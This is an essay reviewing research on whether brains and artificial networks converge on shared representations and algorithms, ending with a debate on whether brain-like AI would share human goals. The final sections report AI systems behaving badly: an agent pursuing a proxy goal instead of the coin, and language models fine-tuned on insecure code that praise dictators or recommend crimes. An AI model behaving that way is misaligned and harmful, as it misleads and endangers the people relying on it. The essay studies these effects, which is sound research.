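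These figures measure how closely a model's resemblance to the brain tracks its capability, so they don't mean that language models are 89% like a brain. The models also weren't independent, since many came from the same few families. The language models read captions of the photographs, while the people in the scanner saw only the photographs. The match therefore has little to do with how brains process language, and probably arises because each caption describes what its photograph shows, such as a dog on a beach.

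Shen and colleagues also found that networks came to resemble the brain early in training. In vision networks, the resemblance reached about 85% of its maximum after a fifth of training, while accuracy was still rising. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance. But networks may just learn easy, widely useful features first, and brains may have those features too. The order of events doesn't show whether a network could have performed as well without brain-like representations.

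### What makes a network resemble the brain

The effects of size, training and data are hard to separate by comparing finished networks, because all three vary at once. In a study from Meta, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues separated them by training eight versions of DINOv3, a vision network that learns from images without labels.

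The largest version's average correlation with the fMRI recordings rose from 0.03 with random weights to 0.09 after training. At the best-matching point in the cortex, the correlation reached 0.45. The average reached half of its final value about 2% of the way through training. Size mattered less than training, since a network with 1.1 billion weights scored only about 11% higher than one with 21 million.

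The team also trained three identical networks on different images. One learned from 10 million photographs of the kind people take, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. Training made all three more like the brain, but the network trained on ordinary photographs resembled it most. Some of the resemblance therefore comes from patterns that occur in almost any image, such as edges, and some from seeing the kinds of things people see. Since all three networks used the same learning algorithm, the differences must come from the data.

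In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner investigated what makes vision networks resemble the brain. They broke down the activity of many differently built networks into dimensions, each a pattern that can be stronger or weaker for a given image. The dimensions that many networks shared were also the ones that best matched human brains. Fewer than ten of these dimensions preserved most of each network's similarity to the brain.

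However, Florian Mahner and colleagues found that people and networks differ in how they choose the odd one out of three images. People relied mostly on what the objects were, while the networks relied more on visual properties such as shape and texture.

Networks and brains seem to share a core of representations. We would expect this kind of match from a shared constraint, because anything that learns to see has to cope with the same world.

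### Better networks that fit the brain no better

If the best networks were converging on the brain's way of seeing, they should match it more and more closely as they improve. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested this with more than 600 networks. They measured how well each one predicted neurons in four visual areas of monkeys, and how closely its mistakes in recognising objects matched those of primates. With C as the amount of computing used in training, in units of 10^13 operations, the scores followed

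neurons: 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behaviour: 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06).

The score for neurons levels off at 0.48 however much computing we add, while the score for behaviour keeps rising towards 1. Halving the remaining gap in the behaviour score takes about 100,000 times as much computing, so the prediction of a perfect match is a long extrapolation. But within the range tested, the networks' behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates after their internal activity had almost stopped doing so.

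Some of the gap between the plateau and a perfect score is probably due to a shortage of brain data, so the networks don't necessarily lack half of what the neurons encode. In their later study, Gokce and colleagues found a plateau in all eight datasets, but scores kept rising when they used more brain recordings to fit the regression. For four of the datasets, the fitted curves would eventually reach a perfect score.

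In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys. The most accurate networks predicted the neurons' responses less well than some less accurate ones. In their 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues report that the best matches to neurons improved as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose to about 70%, then declined as accuracy rose further. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people on a version of this test, matched the neurons only about as well as a small network from 2019.

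The best networks seem to have found clues that monkeys and people don't rely on, such as backgrounds and watermarks. To test this, the 2023 team used data from an online game to train networks to attend to the parts of each image that people consider important. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others, though they used existing architectures and still learned by gradient descent. So two networks can have the same learning algorithm and resemble the brain to different degrees, depending on what people train them to do.

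Shen and colleagues' positive correlation for vision doesn't directly contradict this. They included many weak networks, whose resemblance to the brain increases as they improve, and they compared the networks with blood flow in human brains instead of single neurons in monkeys. The safest conclusion is that vision networks resemble the brain more as they go from poor to competent, but may not resemble it any more as they improve further.

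### Images that only the network recognises

Regression scores can also miss large differences, because researchers usually test networks on natural photographs. A unit that adds the brightness of two pixels responds the same way to brightnesses of 3 and 1 as to 0 and 4. Inputs like these, which a system can't tell apart, are metamers. If a network processes images as we do, its metamers should look alike to us too.

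In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced almost exactly the same response in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image or sound did. When they matched the responses of later layers, people often couldn't recognise the result. For example, a network might respond to an image as if it showed an elephant, while a person saw only meaningless texture.

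Other networks often failed to recognise these images too, so each network seems to have its own quirks. A network's score on the usual brain comparisons didn't reliably predict its performance on this test. Two systems can give the same answers for nearly every photograph we show them and still differ in which changes to an image affect their answers.

### Simpler explanations for the language scores

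Language models can predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with language. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so consecutive sentences produce similar recordings. If we fit a regression to the recordings for the second and fourth sentences of a passage and test it on the third, a model could do quite well just by predicting a recording between those two.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) re-examined three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used in 2021. When the researchers split the sentences at random, as earlier studies had done, a feature containing only timing information predicted brain activity better than the language models did. They then kept neighbouring sentences together when splitting the data, and focused on a dataset in which people read short passages. Language models with random weights had scored surprisingly well on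 this dataset, but they explained no brain activity beyond what sentence length and position in the passage could explain. For trained models, these two features and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of the score, while sentence structure and context added a little.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Language models predicted brain activity in all three languages, so the match is real. But how surprising each word was didn't help to explain which of the models' layers matched the brain best. It should have helped if the match arises because brains and language models both constantly predict the next word, as some researchers had argued. The match may instead come mainly from the meanings of words,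 which any system that understands a story has to represent somehow.

### How networks seemed to grow grid cells

The most striking claim of convergence between brains and networks concerned single cells. In 2005 a team led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells, neurons in the rat brain that each fire when the rat is at any of many places. On a map of the floor, these places form a grid of triangles. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module have the same grid, shifted by different amounts, and the grid spacing usually increases by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

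Grid cells probably help with path integration, which means keeping track of where you are by adding up your own movements, as you might when crossing a dark room. If an animal on a straight track had one module of grid cells whose pattern repeated every three steps and another whose pattern repeated every four, the first would need three cells and the second four, but together these seven cells could tell twelve positions apart. When the animal stepped right, each module would switch to its next cell, wherever the animal was.

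In 2018, two groups reported that artificial networks had developed something similar. Both trained networks to work out an animal's position from information about its movements, and some units became active in grid-like patterns. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei published their results in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, and a DeepMind team led by Andrea Banino published theirs in *Nature*. Cueva and Wei's grids were often square, but in 2019 Ben Sorscher and colleagues trained networks that produced clear triangular grids.

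This looked like excellent evidence of convergence because a triangular grid is a specific and unexpected solution. Li, Deng and Wang (2020) made a stronger claim in the title of their paper, *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, although they wrote in the abstract that the grids appear "under a proper setting of training parameters".

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how much those settings mattered. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit looked grid-like enough, and focused on settings close to those that had worked before. Most of the networks learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres, but very few developed grids.

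The result depended mainly on the form in which the network had to output its position. Networks that output it as a pair of coordinates didn't develop grids. Other networks had output units that imitated place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. These networks didn't develop grids if each unit had a simple bump of activity around one location, but did if a ring of reduced activity surrounded the bump. We can make that shape by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one.

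Some mathematics explains why the ring matters. We can describe any pattern of activity as a sum of ripples, where k is a ripple's frequency and k = 0 means no ripple at all. For a bump of width 1 minus a bump of width 2 with the same total activity, the strength of each ripple is

e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²).

This is 0 at k = 0, about 0.47 at k = 1 and about 0.01 at k = 3. The output units therefore contain mostly ripples of one spacing, and a network that has to produce these outputs tends to build ripples of that spacing itself. If activity can't fall below zero, ripples in different directions tend to combine into a triangular grid. A simple bump has only the term e^(−k²/2), which is largest at k = 0, so it doesn't favour any spacing.

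The programmers had unintentionally built much of the result into the task. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the width of the output bumps set the spacing of the grid, so the networks couldn't predict the spacing in real brains. Almost every network developed only one module, whereas a rodent has several. When the team gave the output units bumps of different sizes and several bumps each, as real place cells have, the networks still tracked their position well but no longer developed grids.

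Even small details could affect the results. Several earlier papers described one way of subtracting the bumps, but their code used another, and the version in the papers didn't produce grids. In a search of settings where the theory predicted grids, only one of 1,086 runs did better than the standard recipe, and two repeats of that run, changing only the random starting weights, did poorly.

Sorscher and colleagues published a rebuttal, and Schaeffer's side replied twice. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They don't think the networks' need for particular settings is fatal, because the brain could have those settings too. They consider it a bigger problem that real place cells don't seem to have the ring of reduced activity.

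Dorrell and Whittington also describe newer models that produce several modules without copying that unrealistic shape. These models have to track position, tell many places apart, and keep their activity low and non-negative. So grid cells may still be a good solution to the problem the brain faces, but that problem is more specific than path integration. The results also still depend partly on chance. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, from 2026, ten runs that differed only in their random starting point averaged 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19.

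Even networks that develop grid cells may not use them as the brain does. In the brain, certain cells fire only when the animal is both at a point on the grid and facing a particular way, and their connections seem to pass activity to the next grid cell as the animal moves. In standard trained networks, this shifting of activity is done mainly by cells that are active in parallel stripes. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, a 2023 study, found that removing a network's grid cells hardly affected its ability to track its position, while removing a group made up mostly of stripe-like cells did much more damage. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that brains and these networks seem to use "fundamentally different path-integration mechanisms", even though the same pattern of activity appears in both.

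### What a high score is evidence for

The grid cell networks also show that a network can score high with few grid cells. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported that some of these networks predicted the activity of one mouse's neurons almost as well as other mice's neurons did. But Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid cells in such networks. They suspect the networks scored high because their activity was more varied, which gave the regression more patterns to combine. In their preliminary test, networks with more varied activity tended to get higher scores, and other researchers have found the same relationship for monkey vision and human hearing.

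A careful study can rule out explanations like this one by holding out the right data and testing simple alternatives. A high score is then good evidence that the network contains much of the same information as the brain region, in a form that a simple formula can extract. That supports at least a limited version of the claim that capable learners share representations.

A resemblance between a trained network and cortex is much weaker evidence about how they learned than about what they learned. Suppose one program finds the best straight line through some points by gradient descent, and another calculates it directly from a formula. Both find the same line, so comparing what they learned will show a perfect match even though their learning algorithms differ. Gokce and Schrimpf even found that certain networks designed for images matched the visual cortex fairly well before training, when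 their weights were still random.

Trained networks would probably resemble the cortex whether it uses backpropagation or something quite different, as long as it learns to recognise the same objects. The likelihood ratio for the unique-solution view is therefore close to 1. Testing more networks like those already studied won't change this much, because nearly all of them learned by gradient descent with backpropagation. A more useful test would be to train copies of one network on the same images with several different learning rules, until they all performed equally well. If only the copies that used backpropagation came to resemble the cortex, the scores would be some evidence about how the cortex learns.

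## Comparing trained networks with one another

Comparing two artificial networks is easier than comparing a network with a brain. Researchers can record every unit without noise, present as many inputs as they like, and train the same network again from a new starting point. If equally capable networks encoded the world in unrelated ways, it would be hard to argue that capable learners share one set of representations. As in the comparisons with cortex, agreement between networks would be much weaker evidence about how they learn than about what they represent.

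### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when their designs, tasks and kinds of data differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, and the hypothesis is that better networks come closer to representing the world itself.

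An image network and a language model have different units, so we can't match them one by one, but we can check whether the two networks represent the same things as similar. We take a set of captioned photographs and give the photographs to the image network and the captions to the language model. Then we find each item's k nearest neighbours in each network. These are the k other items with the most similar patterns of activity. The mutual-nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common.

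In an example with five items and k = 2, the image network puts a poodle near other fluffy white things, while the language model puts it near other canines.

| Item | Neighbours in the image network | Neighbours in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | husky, poodle | husky, poodle | 1 |
| Husky | wolf, poodle | wolf, poodle | 1 |
| Poodle | sheep, cloud | husky, wolf | 0 |
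| Sheep | poodle, cloud | poodle, wolf | 0.5 |
| Cloud | sheep, poodle | sheep, wolf | 0.5 |

The average is 0.6, just a little above the 0.5 expected by chance. Each item has only four possible neighbours, so two random lists would share half of their entries on average. Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours and 1,024 items from Wikipedia, which lowers the score expected by chance to 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

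Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision networks with language models trained only on text. The better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with the vision networks. Language models that agreed more with vision networks also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But the highest agreement was only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

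"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks to converge on similar representations. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks can also get closer to the best representation, if there is one, while small networks may end up with different approximations of it. Finally, networks are biased towards simple solutions, which rules out many of the complicated ones that would fit the same data.

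They also show mathematically that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn by working out which things occur together. Apart from a constant, the similarity they learn between two events a and b is

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If snow appears in 10% of scenes, sledges in 2% and both in 1%, they occur together 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.02) = 5 times as often as they would by chance, and their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. Suppose each scene has exactly one photograph and one sentence. Snow and sledges would then occur together just as often in the photographs as in the text, so an image network and a language model would learn the same similarities.

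Real photographs and sentences don't pair up like this. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how an image could convey a belief in freedom of speech. They also admit that networks may be growing more alike partly because researchers prefer humanlike AI and use similar hardware.

### How large networks can look alike by chance

Other measures, like the distance method used on brains, compare every pair of items. A network's table of similarities between items is called its kernel. A standard measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives a score of 1 if two networks' kernels match perfectly apart from overall scale.

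In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that scores like this tend to rise as networks get larger, even if the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. If two networks each have d units that produce only random noise, their CKA score on n items will be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for 128 units, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096.

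The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to compare, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600 and so have more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that photographs no longer went with their own captions. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and found the threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then turned the original score s into a calibrated score,

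(s − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if s was below t. For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with how good the language model was. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and scores no longer rose steadily with model size. The mutual-nearest-neighbour score hardly changed, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. There was little to correct, because chance agreement on neighbours was already tiny and doesn't depend on width.

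Most of the evidence for convergence in the networks' overall layout had gone, although a correlation of 0.45 isn't zero. The networks increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared language models with networks that process video. They call their result a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis and name it after Aristotle, Plato's student. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, another 2026 paper, also reports that performance is linked to similarity only on the nearest-neighbour measure.

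### Looking for neighbours among millions

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) exposed a separate problem with the agreement on neighbours by adding more items. With only 1,024 items, a photograph of a car may have no close match, so its nearest neighbour in both networks is some other vehicle. With a million items, the vision network's nearest neighbour can be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car, so the networks disagree even though both matches are sensible.

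With 10 neighbours, agreement between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million. This was still far above chance, but the two networks shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred.

The test becomes stricter as the collection grows, because the ten closest items out of 15 million are much more alike than the ten closest out of 1,024. That can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, agreement between vision and language stayed about the same whatever the collection's size. Vision and language networks seem to agree on broad categories but not on how to arrange the items within them.

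The neighbourhoods that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction were also fairly broad, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) likewise found that image and text models match more closely in their coarse groups than in the structure inside those groups.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether better language models still agree more with vision models. With a million items and 10 neighbours, the trend disappeared. Even with the original 1,024 items, newer models did not follow the trend when the team ranked models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly continued when they used tests closer to predicting text.

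One explanation is that captions leave out most of what is in a photograph. To test this, the team had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions raised agreement at first, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. By one measure, which compares the order of all the distances between items, agreement between vision and language reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision networks. By CKA, which depends more on coarse structure, it reached 83–92%.

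The 2024 paper had accepted that two networks can agree only as far as their data contain the same information, but left open whether this limit matters in practice. The newer results from Koepke and colleagues suggest that it does. They don't refute the hypothesis as a forecast, since future networks might still converge. The team mostly improved the language models while keeping the vision networks fixed, and left the effect of improving both for later work.

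Agreement between networks that process the same kind of data gives more support to the view that capable learners share representations. Six language models from different families had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in how they arranged descriptions within a category. But language models share much of their training text and design, which could explain much of this agreement.

### What the networks might be converging on

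Even if networks converge, they may not be converging on reality. *Reality and Practice*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the evidence for convergence and the mathematics, but argues that the Platonic interpretation follows from neither. The formulas compare only relations among data, such as which items are similar and which events occur together, and would work just as well if no ideal object lay behind the data. The paper draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to suggest that vision and language match because human practices connect them. On this view, the shared pattern reflects how people currently use images and words, and could change as their practices do.

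Huh and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that we could treat the statistical pattern of observations as the Platonic reality without assuming a true state of the world behind it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. I think this objection is mostly about wording, because networks could still converge on a representation of the distribution.

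*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more practical difficulty, which is that we can't tell from correlations what a pattern of activity represents. If huskies and snow always appear together in a collection of photographs, a network that detects huskies will group the photographs in the same way as one that detects snow. The two networks would differ only on photographs that show one without the other, such as a husky on a beach.

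Trained networks may develop similar representations because they model the same world, or because they learn from photographs and sentences that people chose to produce. The difference matters for forecasting. In the first case, an AI that learned from its own experiments should end up with representations like those of today's models. In the second, it could turn out quite different.

### Two ways to add on a clock

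Networks with similar representations could still use them differently. To compare their procedures, researchers study tasks small enough that they can work out how a trained network does them. They often use modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where 3 hours after 10 is 1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. The networks learned from the same sums but did not always use the same method. Many placed the numbers around a circle and then used one of two procedures, which are easier to follow on an ordinary 12-hour clock.

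Give each number an angle of 30 degrees per hour and represent it by the cosine and sine of that angle. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). The "clock" procedure adds the angles by multiplying these coordinates:

cosine of the sum: 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sine of the sum: 0.5 × 1 + (−0.87) × 0 = 0.5.

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

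The "pizza" procedure instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which is (0.25, 0.07). This point lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at 15 degrees. Doubling 15 degrees gives 30, so the answer is again 1. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 1 is on this line. For example, the midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195 degrees. Doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30. So the network only needs to compute which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint.

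The pizza procedure has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Pairs that are nearly opposite also cause trouble, because their midpoints are close to the centre. If A and B are the angles of the two numbers and C is the angle of a possible answer, the procedures score that answer as follows:

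clock: cos(A + B − C)

pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C).

The clock always gives the correct answer a score of 1. The pizza gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. Networks compensate by using several circles that order the numbers differently, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer 33% of the time, and three circles together did so 91% of the time.

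Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart. In one network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The network's design strongly affected which procedure it learned. Networks with strong attention, which makes multiplication easier, tended to learn the clock, while those with weak attention tended to learn the pizza. Some networks seemed to combine the two.

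Many networks did neither. By the team's strict test, only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged them along lines or in more complicated curves, most of which the team did not explain. So even with one easy task, one set of data and one learning algorithm, networks learned different solutions.

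### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. Their proposed algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about working out a number from its remainders.

The earlier example, 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, can be split into two easier problems. Dividing 10 and 3 by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 0, so the answer must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Dividing them by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 5 leaves 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must do the same. The only number from 0 to 11 that meets both conditions is 1.

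This doesn't work directly with 59, which is prime, but networks can do something similar. Suppose the answer is 20. One group of units might respond to 20 and to numbers that differ from it by a small multiple of 11, such as 9 and 31. Another might respond to 20 and to numbers that differ from it by a small multiple of 7, such as 13 and 27. Each group narrows the answer to several numbers, and 20 is the only number they share.

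McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of groups a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and their trained networks closely matched this prediction. They found units of the expected kind in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. They call the method an abstract algorithm, meaning a general plan that leaves some steps open. For example, programmers consider exploring a maze by visiting all the nearest places first to be one algorithm, no matter how a program stores its list of places.

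In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a follow-up paper, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question whether the clock procedure occurs at all. They downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong's team had released, and looked at the activity entering the first layer after attention. Both had the disc of midpoints that the pizza procedure requires. So did most of the clock and pizza networks they trained themselves, and they conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice". In networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together, however, the activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which becomes the disc when flattened.

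So part of the dispute is about what the networks do, and further experiments could settle it. The rest is about how much detail to use when describing the procedures. The clock and the pizza are the same if we say only that they combine several rough clues to the answer, but they differ in how they calculate each clue.

The answer is also mixed if we judge by whether findings carry over from one kind of network to the other. Someone who studied only pizza networks could correctly predict how many circles a clock network needs for a much larger clock, but would wrongly expect it to have trouble with opposite numbers.

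McCracken and colleagues' description makes a prediction about the number of groups, and that prediction could have turned out wrong, so the description wouldn't fit just any procedure. Anyone who claims that all practical learners share an algorithm also needs a description whose predictions could fail.

### The same picture from two different networks

The networks that learned modular addition were all trained with gradient descent. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output but were found in very different ways.

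One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network produced each picture by taking the position of each point and giving its colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site randomly changed the networks behind them to produce the next generation. The networks could also gain new units and connections. Nobody set a target, and over many generations visitors found thousands of recognisable images, including a skull.

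Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form without changing what it computed. They then gave the same layout new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked identical.

We can also draw each unit's activity as a picture, because the networks' only inputs are positions. In the bred network, the two sides of the skull were symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and separate units handled features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most units showed irregular patches, and the symmetry appeared only in the final output.

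The difference showed when the team changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it handles the two sides of the skull separately, and "entangled", because features that should be independent affect each other.

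This result comes from only a few small networks that each draw one picture. The trained network didn't need to learn that skulls are symmetrical, because it only had to draw one. If a network had to draw thousands of faces, learning symmetry once and reusing it might well be easier. That would follow from Huh and colleagues' argument about multiple tasks, so the result doesn't show that large networks fail to converge.

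The evidence from language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it didn't use one procedure for all addition. But *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes later research on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, which found that it uses the same compact circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. So at least some language models reuse a general procedure where they could have learned several separate ones.

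The skull networks come close to providing what comparisons with the brain lack, a test in which networks learn the same thing by different rules. But the two methods also differed in other ways. The bred network started small and grew, people chose which versions survived, and nobody was trying to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that evolution would often produce fractured networks too if it had a single fixed target. If they are right, the lack of a target may matter more than the learning rule, and two learners with the same algorithm could organise the same knowledge very differently.

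## What a shared learning algorithm would reveal about an AI's goals

Cannell and Byrnes both expect powerful AI to learn in roughly the way brains do, but they disagree about what it will want.

Cannell's argument in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* goes like this:

1. What a learner becomes depends on its objective, its architecture and its training environment.
2. Highly intelligent systems mostly end up with the same main objectives.
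3. Their architectures mostly converge too.
4. So most of the differences between them come from the training environment.
5. AI will grow up in human culture, learning our languages and knowledge.
6. So AI will be familiar and humanlike.

Byrnes argues in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that:

1. The goals of a brain-like learner depend on its reward function.
2. The same learning algorithm can work with a thousand different reward functions.
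3. Developers can, and by default will, choose reward functions unlike those of any human or animal.
4. So AIs that share a learning algorithm could have wildly different goals, though they might act alike for a while.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that engineers will probably work out something like the cortex's learning algorithm and mostly ignore the parts of the brain that calculate reward. They will then put in whatever reward function is easy and obvious, and adjust it by trial and error. An AI doesn't need to regulate a heartbeat or fear big hairy spiders, so engineers have little reason to copy the brain's reward function.

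The two arguments conflict over whether objectives converge. If objectives don't converge, an AI could learn from human culture and still have very strange goals.

### The same means to different ends

Agents with different final goals often seek the same means, such as money, knowledge and survival. This tendency is called instrumental convergence, and both writers accept it.

Suppose three AIs each have $1 million and can double their money every year by investing it. One wants paperclips, one wants forests and one wants telescopes, and each cares only about how much it has bought by the end of the tenth year. Spending the money immediately would buy $1 million worth, but investing it and waiting to spend it until the end would buy $1,024 million worth. All three should therefore invest until the end, and before then nobody could tell from their investments which one wanted paperclips.

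Cannell argues that any strong intelligence needs a drive for empowerment, which roughly means having many options in the future. All three AIs in the example seek empowerment, but they would have the same final goal only if they never spent the money.

Cannell admits that empowerment alone would be unsafe. An animal with no other drive would keep accumulating food and power but would rarely raise young, so evolution added drives such as lust and love. Cannell also agrees with Byrnes that a full description of the human reward function might take thousands of lines of code. So even on Cannell's account, an AI would lack some important human motives unless its developers supplied them. Cannell expects developers to copy them from the brain. They might, but a shared learning algorithm wouldn't guarantee it.

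The two also disagree about how many of our motives are innate. Cannell thinks children learn to seek social status because they soon notice that their parents' beliefs affect what happens to them, and try to control those beliefs much as they learn to control their own limbs. Byrnes thinks the drive for status is innate, because people often do things that help them without understanding why those things help. For example, someone with a quick temper may benefit because others learn not to cause trouble, but that isn't why the person gets angry. If Cannell is right, an AI raised among people would develop more of our motives by itself, though it might seek things like status only as a means to something else.

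A programming mistake at OpenAI tests more directly whether the environment or the reward matters more. In 2019 a team there was training a language model to write text that people rated highly, but a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people rated lowest. Raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. It still wrote fluent English, which it had learned from human text, but the bug had reversed its goal.

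### One reward, several possible goals

Goals may vary even more than Byrnes's argument suggests, because the same reward can lead to different goals. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described a general version of this problem, which they called underspecification. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies were about equally accurate on the usual test, which used ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted photographs, such as pixelated ones.

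In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that goals can be underspecified too. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. During training, an agent would have earned the same reward whether its goal was to reach the coin or the end of the level.

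The outcome of training a particular model on particular data may sometimes be fairly predictable, even if it is undesirable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examined how training a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other ways. The researchers varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset, but found no strong examples of runs that fitted the data just as well and left the model better behaved elsewhere.

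### Whether misaligned models go wrong in the same way

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, by accident. They gave a finished language model extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, and 6% of those to a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

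In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different bad advice had undergone nearly the same internal change. We can treat the activity in a layer as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. The average difference in activity between misaligned and aligned answers is a direction in that space. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated, and it was above 0.8 for most pairs of models. Removing one model's direction from its activity at every layer cut its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 78% and 90% of their misalignment.

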